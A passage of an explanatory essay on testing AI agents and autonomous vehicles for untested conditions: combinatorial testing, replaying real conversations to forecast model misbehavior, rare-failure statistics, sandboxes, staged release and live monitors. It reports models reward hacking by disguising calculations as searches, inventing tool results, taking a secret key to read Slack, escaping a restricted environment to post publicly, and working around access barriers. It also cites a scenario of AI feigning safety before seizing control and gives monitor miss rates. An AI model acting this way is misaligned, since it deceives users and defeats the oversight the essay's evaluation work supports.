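
The remaining problem is that conditions occur together. Some of the policies coped with each of two shifts separately but nearly always failed when both were present. Suppose a coding agent edits software and runs commands on a company's computers. Its developer wants to be sure that it never deletes files outside its assigned folder. The list has 12 attributes, including the programming language, run length, free disk space, the agent's access rights and whether a person is watching. If each has four values, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations. At ten minutes per run, testing them one after another would take about 319 years.

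Covering every *pair* of values takes far fewer runs. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, and each has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 66 × 16 = 1,056 pairs of values to cover. Each run has a value for every attribute, so it covers 66 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 1,056.

A smaller case shows how this works. With three attributes and two values each, there are eight combinations, but four runs are enough for the pairs:

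| Run | Disk space | Access rights | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ample | Limited | Yes |
| 2 | Ample | Broad | No |
| 3 | Short | Limited | No |
| 4 | Short | Broad | Yes |

Any two columns of the table contain all four pairs of values. Engineers call such a table a *covering array*. If the agent deletes old backups whenever disk space is short and its rights are broad, run 4 will expose the problem. But if it deletes them only when nobody is watching as well, it will pass all four runs, because no run combines all three conditions.

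Covering triples or larger groups takes more runs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give a rough way to estimate the number. If each attribute has *v* values and the tests must cover every group of *n*, the ideal number of tests is vⁿ, and the actual number may be two or three times that. For the coding agent, this gives:

| Groups to cover | Number of groups | Ideal number of runs | Two to three times the ideal |
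|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,056 | 16 | 32–48 |
| Triples | 14,080 | 64 | 128–192 |
| Groups of four | 126,720 | 256 | 512–768 |
| Groups of six | 3,784,704 | 4,096 | 8,192–12,288 |

How far down the table a developer needs to go depends on how many conditions it takes to set off a failure. Kuhn's group at NIST, the US standards institute, studied this in ordinary software. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a two-condition failure, in which a device failed when its altitude adjustment was set to zero and its flow volume to less than 2.2 liters per minute. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures took only one or two conditions, and none took more than six.

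Some famous failures needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and a number conversion in the software could not handle the larger value. Testing conditions in pairs is not always enough, though. On the planning software for a NASA spacecraft, such tests caught over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

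NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that tests covering all groups of four to six conditions can be "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to find every defect. The evidence may make the method look more effective than it is, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough detail to count the conditions, and failures with complicated triggers are probably harder to document. An earlier NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

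### Do the software findings apply to learned systems?

A plausible reason ordinary software fails in simple ways is that programmers write simple rules, such as "if altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2", and rarely write rules with ten conditions. Nobody writes the rules inside a neural network, which can combine hundreds of input features in a single decision. Its failures might still have simple triggers, but the software studies provide little evidence that they do.

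Papers that apply the method to machine learning tend to rely on the finding from software that most failures involve only a few conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) cites the software evidence, while *TestifAI* (2026) more carefully calls this an assumption of the method. The robot results partly support the idea. Many failures in learned systems need only one condition, such as a delay, so simple tests will find a lot of them. But the results do not show how many failures remain once a system has passed.

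Learned systems also behave less consistently. Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering conditions are present, so one run per pair may be enough. A coding agent might delete the backups in only one run out of ten under those conditions. With 40 runs, each pair of values appears 2.5 times on average, and the developer would have roughly a 77% chance of missing the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need 29 runs with that pair, which means repeating the whole set about 12 times. That makes 480 runs, still far fewer than 16.8 million.

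A developer can't skip testing a pair of conditions just because the training data include it. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with several simple kinds of model, examined what happens when some combinations are much more common than others in the training data. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and adding more data did not always help.

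The result also depends on how the engineer divides the conditions into attributes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, provides an example. If "change to the image" and "change to the question" are two attributes, covering all pairs means trying every image change with every question change. If the engineer splits each into a type of change and a strength, covering all pairs takes far fewer tests but leaves many complete combinations of image change and question change untested. The engineer could truthfully report covering every pair in either case.

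For agents, the order of events may be the most serious difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's run can be a sequence of hundreds of steps. An agent may ask for help if the disk is full before it starts, but it may delete something if the disk fills up halfway through a backup. The developer can partly capture this by adding an attribute for when the disk fills up, with values such as "before the run", "early", "midway" and "near the end", but this covers the timing of only one event, and a long run may contain many.

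## The case for sampling real use instead of writing a list

The company with the invoice agent could test it without listing any conditions, by giving it last year's invoices in a simulated payment system and seeing what it does with each. These might include cases that no one on the safety team would have thought of, such as a bill in two currencies or a supplier who changed banks during a dispute. Unusual cases would also appear about as often as they do in real work, so the company could estimate how often the agent will go wrong. Tests that cover every pair of listed conditions don't provide that estimate, because they may include a rare pair as often as a common one.

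OpenAI gives the fullest statement of this view. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from an earlier model with a new model before its release, a method they call *deployment simulation*. OpenAI's companion article, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), explains that written tests cover only the misbehavior someone thought to measure, and that testers often choose prompts because earlier models failed on them, which makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use. Models can also recognize many written tests as tests, whereas GPT-5.2 classified only about 5% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the rate for real conversations.

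### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for a pancake recipe, gets one, and then asks how much flour 14 people will need. The researchers could use this conversation in five steps.

1. **Sample conversation openings.** They choose user messages at random from recent conversations and keep everything up to and including the chosen message. Here, they keep the recipe and the question about flour.
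2. **Regenerate the reply.** They discard the old model's answer about flour and have the new model answer instead, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit for new misbehavior.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. **Estimate rates.** The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of known misbehaviors and fix the instructions that a grading model will use for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
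5. **Check after release.** They run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

This procedure doesn't require a list of conditions, but its fourth step still depends on a list of failures. It also simplifies real conversations. The new model writes only one reply, so the user never reacts to it, and any earlier replies come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

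The sample doesn't cover all use either. It includes only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For the main study, the researchers also left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. If a new model tended to misread attached contracts, replaying more of these conversations would not reveal it.

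### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, some involving forbidden content, such as harassment, and others involving deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The second was that their forecasts would be more accurate than those based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

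They registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release. On April 20, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation, but did not look at the real results until the next day. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the competing forecasts. Both mistakes had made their own method look better.

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. Among forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. It was right 84% of the time when the researchers included the deception categories, for which no challenging prompts existed.

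Thirteen cases is a small number, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4; the others are retrospective. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in one category, extremism, where none of the models failed on any prompt, so the test could not indicate a direction of change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

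The challenging prompts also came from real use, but they were selected for difficulty. The comparison therefore suggests that a representative sample predicts ordinary behavior better than a set of hard cases does. It doesn't show how either would compare with tests written from a list of attributes, because the study didn't include such tests.

OpenAI reports that the forecasts of actual rates were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse, as these examples show (all figures are per 100,000 replies).

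| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in false claims about tools almost exactly, while assuming no change would have missed it. But for fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that of the no-change assumption, so the first hypothesis failed.

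The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is somewhat reassuring, since large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the developer doesn't know before release which categories will change this much, and so can't know when to trust the simulation over the previous rate.

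The evidence for the second hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the challenging prompts, is also weaker than it first looked. After the corrections, the result was just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

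The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. A model does this when it uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. In the pancake conversation, the model might use the browser to multiply the flour and present this as a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers intended. The amount of flour could be correct, but the user would have a false idea of where it came from.

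Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so the audit would have revealed the behavior before the real release. The old conversations did not need to contain any calculator hacking, because the new model produced it in reply to ordinary questions. The behavior was also fairly common, so a large sample contained many instances.

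A written list might well have included "the user asks for a calculation" and "the browser is available", but testers who checked only whether the sums were right would have found nothing wrong. The discovery depended on an audit that looked for unfamiliar behavior, and developers could run the same kind of audit on replies to written tests. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they tested the audit on it. They call the result limited evidence about what the audit can detect, because it rests on one relatively common behavior.

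The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, using openings from its own real conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. Since the openings now came from GPT-5.4's real use, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The difference between the two simulations showed how much the older conversations had contributed to the error.

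The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's. They say they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can obtain future conversations. Still, a developer who had relied on the forecast would have expected calculator hacking to become rarer than under GPT-5.2, but it more than tripled. Even a test that uses real conversations can be unrealistic if the tools around the model behave differently than they do in deployment.

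Even removing personal details can distort the results. When OpenAI replayed conversations with a later model, the graders flagged more fabricated facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, says some of this increase may have been a side effect of removing identifying information. The card calls the method "still experimental" and says some of its estimates are significantly biased.

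### Replaying the work of agents

The environment matters even more for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and the result of each depends on files, servers and other programs that have since changed. The developer could connect the new model to live systems, but the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

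OpenAI has since used this method on a much more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that researchers replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior and 73 of Sol's. In one run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. A safety team could have listed "the agent can reach another program's secret key" as a condition, but might not have thought to combine it with a routine debugging request.

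The choice of sessions can affect comparisons between models. Anthropic collected coding sessions in which its models Claude Opus 4.6 or versions of the newer Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut each session just before the destructive act and had both models continue from there. The newer model was less destructive on both models' sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions they used. Because the researchers deliberately chose bad cases, the results cannot show how often either model is destructive in ordinary work.

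### How large a sample rare failures require

A sample can reveal only failures that happen often enough to appear in it. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation out of 10 million, and its developer replays 1 million. The probability of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or roughly 10%. The developer would therefore miss the failure about nine times out of ten. If the service then handled 100 million conversations a day, it would produce about ten such failures daily.

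A sample with no failures puts an upper limit on how common failures are. After *n* conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). For 1 million conversations, the limit is 3 in a million. Lowering it to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

The monitor in the Astra test flagged no runs at a higher severity level, which was for misbehavior that is part of a broader plan against the user's or company's interests. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags could still be as high as 3 in 54,218, or about 1 in 18,000 similar tasks.

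As in the road test, the sample must resemble future use. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Auditors may need several examples to detect an unfamiliar kind of failure. For their third hypothesis, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any new misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They wanted only a 0.5% chance that a given misbehavior would appear fewer than ten times. To meet that standard, it must occur in about 1 in 35,000 conversations, or 20 times on average in a sample of that size. The audit found no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4, but this is weak evidence about anything rarer.

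OpenAI says its experiments can, in practice, estimate the rates of known misbehaviors down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer misbehaviors, it recommends targeted tests and having experts try to make the model fail.

### When the new model has new abilities

Past conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that did not exist at the time. If a developer gives a chatbot access to users' bank accounts for the first time, no old conversation will contain a request to move money, so replaying ten times as many would not help.

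Williams and colleagues accept this. They write that their results are not evidence that the method will work when a new model is suddenly much more capable, and that new abilities could create rare dangers that old conversations do not elicit. New products, world events and the time of year can also change what people ask.

There is some evidence that gradual change is manageable. In one test, researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these older conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The older conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations are still of some use, at least for ordinary chat, and public ones can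 also help outside auditors, who cannot see a company's private records.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem caused by a larger change in ability. Staff had begun using a model built to work on its own for very long periods. They asked it to take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met this obstacle.

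OpenAI says its existing tests had not caught this kind of failure. Replaying runs from earlier models might have shown that the new model would keep trying where those models had stopped. It would probably not have shown that the new model could escape, because a simulated environment is unlikely to reproduce a weakness that nobody knows about.

After this and other incidents, the company paused access and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behavior in use.

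### What developers still need to write down

When there is no past use to sample, the natural starting point is a description of the new ability. The bank chatbot's developer could write down that the chatbot can now transfer money, that a transfer may be irreversible, and that an account may have two owners who disagree, and then test each condition before any customer encounters it. A company releasing its first product is in the same position because it has no earlier conversations of its own to replay.

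A list is also useful for dangerous conditions that are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on written workplace tasks in which the model had just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. These rates cannot be compared directly with the rates of serious misbehavior in the replayed coding tasks, because every run included a barrier and most of the situations were low-stakes. But the test measured a tendency that could be hard to measure in a random sample if few tasks contain a barrier.

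Developers can also combine the two methods. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for this. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only when a user asks the model to delete something, and 1% of conversations include such a request. The failure rate among those conversations is then 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1 million of them would contain ten failures on average, whereas a random sample of 1 million conversations would probably contain none. The developer needs enough old conversations that include deletion requests, and still has to guess that these requests are risky, as it would when writing a list.

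The graders also need a list. When researchers removed a category of misbehavior from their monitor's instructions, it usually still flagged a problem but rated it less serious. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the monitor would still have given 95% of the most serious real cases at least the second-highest severity level that it used in practice, but fewer than half would have received the highest. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases in the highest levels, so they could have missed many failures that the monitor had flagged.

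After reviewers find failures in a sample, they still have to work out what those failures have in common. OpenAI's researchers sorted GPT-5.5's flagged coding runs by the user's situation and what the model did wrong, and placed 86% of them in recurring patterns. In one pattern, the model treated existing work as its own. In another, it began making changes when the user had only asked a question. The developer can use each pattern to add a condition to the list, such as "the folder already contains someone else's unfinished work".

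## The case for designing for conditions nobody listed

Adding a condition to the list after each failure makes a system much safer only if a modest number of conditions cause most of the failures. In his talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on self-driving safety, argued that this may not be true of driving, because a car may face so many different rare dangers that engineers will never find enough of them, whether they write a list or sample real roads. People who hold this view want developers to limit the harm a system can do in conditions nobody expected.

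### Why fixing known problems may not be enough

Suppose two self-driving systems each run into a condition they handle dangerously about once every 10,000 hours. The first has ten such conditions, and each comes up once in 100,000 hours. The second has 1,000, and each comes up once in 10 million hours. The total risk is the same:

10 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/10,000

If engineers fix ten conditions in each system, they remove all of the first system's risk but only 1% of the second's.

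Test driving also reveals less about the second system, because any given one of its conditions would usually not come up in a million hours.

| | Ten conditions | 1,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events in 1 million test hours | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different conditions seen | Almost certainly all 10 | About 95 |
| Time between dangerous events once engineers fix those | No more events | About 11,000 hours |

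In Koopman's example, a car can encounter 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of test driving, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world, would reveal 1% of them. Fixing those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. This kind of risk is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they matter a great deal.

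Koopman did not show that driving has a heavy tail, and the slide that describes the real world this way has a question mark in its title. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail "could" prevent engineers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points to the many ways ordinary things combine. Someone resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be about to cross the road, but someone holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably directing traffic, and the car must wait until that person turns the sign around. Good training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it can't include every arrangement that changes what they mean.

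The size of the tail also depends on how one counts conditions. Koopman's team once found a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. A child in a yellow raincoat and a construction worker in a yellow vest are two rare conditions, but one fix might cover both. Suppose the 1,000 conditions above came in 20 families of 50, and each family had a single cause. In a million hours, the car would encounter each family five times on average, and the engineers would have about an 87% chance of seeing all 20. They could then remove most of the risk if each fix worked for the whole family, but that is a large assumption. Koopman cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses.

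A heavy tail also hinders fixing failures more than measuring them. If a chatbot had 1,000 kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10 million messages, OpenAI's replay method could not estimate the rate of any one kind. But a replay of a million messages would contain about 100 failures in total. If the graders recognized them, the developer would learn that the model was too dangerous to release, though not how to make it much safer.

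### Limiting what a system can do

The most direct protection against an unlisted condition is to restrict what the system can do in any condition. Suppose the invoice agent can pay only suppliers on an approved register, and no more than $20,000 a day. The company then can't lose more than $20,000 in a day, whether the agent misreads a decimal point, acts on a forged email or fails for a reason nobody predicted.

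Koopman recommends building a system in two parts. The "doer" does the work and may rely on machine learning. The "checker" is a simple conventional program that triggers a safety response whenever the doer leaves a region that engineers have defined as safe. They make this region smaller than necessary to keep the checker simple. Since safety depends entirely on the checker, the doer does not have to meet the same standard.

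In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for AI agents. They want each agent to run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with only the permissions its task requires, and the software around it to refuse unknown actions by default. They argue that training relies on a limited set of examples, whereas a list of permitted tools works the same way in any situation. They also sorted 52 past incidents by the kind of safeguard that could have prevented or reduced the harm, but picking the right safeguard is much easier after an incident than before it.

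Following the same rule may have different consequences in a new situation. For example, paying an approved supplier is safe until a thief takes over the supplier's bank account.

It also matters whether developers list what an agent may do or what it may not. Forgetting to permit a harmless action makes the agent less useful, but forgetting to forbid a dangerous one may get someone hurt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent combines the two approaches. The agent may read files and edit those in its project without further checks. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands, against more than 20 default rules about what to block. The software also suspends user-granted permissions known to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such permissions "will inevitably be incomplete".

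Permissions also work only if someone sets them up correctly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on the test environment's configuration to contain its models during security tests, and that a mistake in one left them connected to the internet. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every such test, and its own computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

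### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions and stopping

Limiting a self-driving car's permissions isn't enough to make it safe, because the car has to be allowed to move. Koopman therefore wants cars to detect unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously, for example by pulling over or asking a remote human for help.

One way to detect conditions nobody listed is to compare new sensor data with the training data. If a car has trained on dry and wet roads, data from a frozen road may look very different from both, and a program can slow the car when the difference is too large. Inconsistent results are another warning sign. Madala and Do describe a pedestrian who appears in one camera frame and vanishes from the next, and another whom the laser sensor detects but the cameras miss. A program could watch for either problem without a list of possible causes.

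*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes finding a safe place to stop as complex, and recognizing the need to stop as even harder. A car might classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a flimsy piece of plastic that is safe to drive through. That classification is correct but leaves out what the tape means. If nothing in training made that meaning matter, a detector based on the same training may not flag anything unusual. Koopman adds that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in such situations. Even when a car asks for help, the remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand the scene.

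Stopping can also do harm. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It requested remote help, but almost immediately began to pull out of the traffic lane without waiting for an answer, dragging her 20 feet.

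The robotaxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", in which the car is supposed to pose as little danger as possible. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this response because the public and local officials had criticized its cars for blocking traffic.

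Staying put would have been much safer for this pedestrian, but stopping can be dangerous elsewhere. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively linked these to an injury, but a car that stops because its software can't interpret its surroundings can delay a fire engine. The right response depends on what is around the car, so engineers designing a safe stop still have to consider the conditions in which it will happen.

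The danger grows when many cars stop at once. During a concert in San Francisco, an overloaded phone network reportedly stranded a group of robotaxis on a street unrelated to the event. A power failure or an earthquake could do the same on a larger scale. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) raises a related problem for companies that plan to fix each rare condition after a near miss. If one event triggers many such conditions together, there may be no earlier near miss to learn from.

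An AI agent can also stop at a bad moment. If it halts while moving a company's customer records to a new database, the records may be split between the old database and the new one. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into reversible steps, but they have to do so before the agent starts.

### Widening use in stages

*Staged release* means widening a system's use in steps, with checks between them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend steps small enough that the system never faces conditions extremely different from those in which developers have evaluated it. For example, if a model's behavior may get worse the longer it runs, its developer could limit runs to one hour at first, then two, then four, and stop extending the limit if failures become more common. This can work even if the developer doesn't know why long runs cause failures.

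Clymer and colleagues combine staged release with *fault tolerance*, which means designing a system so that no single failure is disastrous. A car with an independent brake on each wheel can still stop if one brake cable snaps. Similarly, a developer might have two "watchdog" models check everything an agent does, so that serious harm happens only if the agent and both watchdogs fail.

Suppose each of the three fails in one case out of 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail in one case out of a million. If longer runs raise each failure rate to one in 20, all three fail in one case out of 8,000. The developer should notice individual failures becoming more common well before a combined failure is likely, and can then go back to shorter runs.

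As with the invoice agent and its human approver, this reasoning breaks down if the failures have a common cause. The agent and its watchdogs might have similar blind spots because they learned from similar data, or the agent might find a trick that fools both watchdogs. Clymer and colleagues warn that such failures could be catastrophic and come without warning. In their most extreme example, AI systems pretend to be safe and then suddenly act together to take control. They propose listing the possible common causes and showing that each is unlikely, but say their own list is probably incomplete. Developers therefore still have to write a list, but of reasons several models might fail at once rather than of every situation the models might meet.

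OpenAI's model for very long tasks shows what staged release can and can't do. Only staff had access, so OpenAI could pause use of the model when it began getting around restrictions. Engineers added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

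A small first stage reduces the number of runs but does not limit the damage one run can do. During the limited release, the model posted its contest entry on GitHub against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and copied the method.

The first users may also differ from later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the US government. Anthropic restored access to Claude Mythos 5 only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government was mainly worried that hackers would misuse such models. These releases could also expose unexpected failures, but a cybersecurity team is unlikely to make the same requests as a teenager or a hospital clerk.

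Staged release is least useful when conditions change suddenly. If the invoice agent's bank replaces its payment software overnight, there is no intermediate stage in which to notice a problem. The agent may have worked well for a year, but only with the old software.

### Halting a run

Live monitoring is meant to catch a failure as it happens. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight detectors watch a model continuously and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

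Half an hour may be soon enough to stop a model that is slowly moving through a network, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. A monitor can prevent that only if it checks each action before it happens. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents does this, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares it with human review. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%.

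The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result suggests that people may approve almost everything if a system stops too often to ask them what to do.

The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

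False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. In the same evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent taking 500 harmless actions would trigger two false alarms on average. If every alarm ended the run and the alarms were independent, only about 13% of such runs would finish. Anthropic therefore lets the agent look for a safer approach after a block, and stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This makes long tasks practical but also gives a misbehaving agent more chances to find an action the classifier will miss.

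### Fewer and simpler assumptions

All these measures depend on assumptions about future conditions, but defenders argue that the assumptions are fewer and simpler than those behind a full list. The $20,000 limit works only if the bank enforces it, the agent can't raise it, and a late payment does less harm than a wrong one. The company can check the first two conditions before each run. The third may be false for a clinic that needs its oxygen delivered, but a manager can consider that without imagining every way an invoice might mislead the agent.

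This reply is most convincing when a simple measurement can reveal the danger. A checker needs only the car's speed to enforce a speed limit, but it has to detect a pedestrian to prevent the car from hitting them, and it may make the same mistake as the system it is checking. Koopman recommended checkers for a vehicle's control and planning software, but put only question marks next to the part that uses machine learning to perceive the world.

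A developer can stop a public chatbot from moving money or deleting files, but no simple permission can block bad medical advice while allowing good advice, because both consist of ordinary words. The developer has to rely on another model to judge the answer, and that model may also fail in conditions that nobody listed.

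## How many hazards expert lists miss

A developer's reliance on these other safeguards should depend partly on how much the written list leaves out. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, and note that neither HAZOP nor failure mode and effects analysis guarantees a complete list. Researchers can't count missing entries directly, so they have estimated the number by comparing separate teams' lists and by checking lists against later problems. Most of these studies concern military equipment or chemical plants. They count hazards and their causes, not conditions of use, so they are only an indirect guide to lists of deployment conditions.

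### Two teams and one set of requirements

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, used a competition for a British defense contract. Two contractors were designing rival versions of the same equipment for a land vehicle, and each had to keep a list of hazards. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on the early safety work and the other spent 350.

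An independent auditor compared the two lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared the lists again at the end.

| | Midpoint | Midpoint, without features later dropped | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
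| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |

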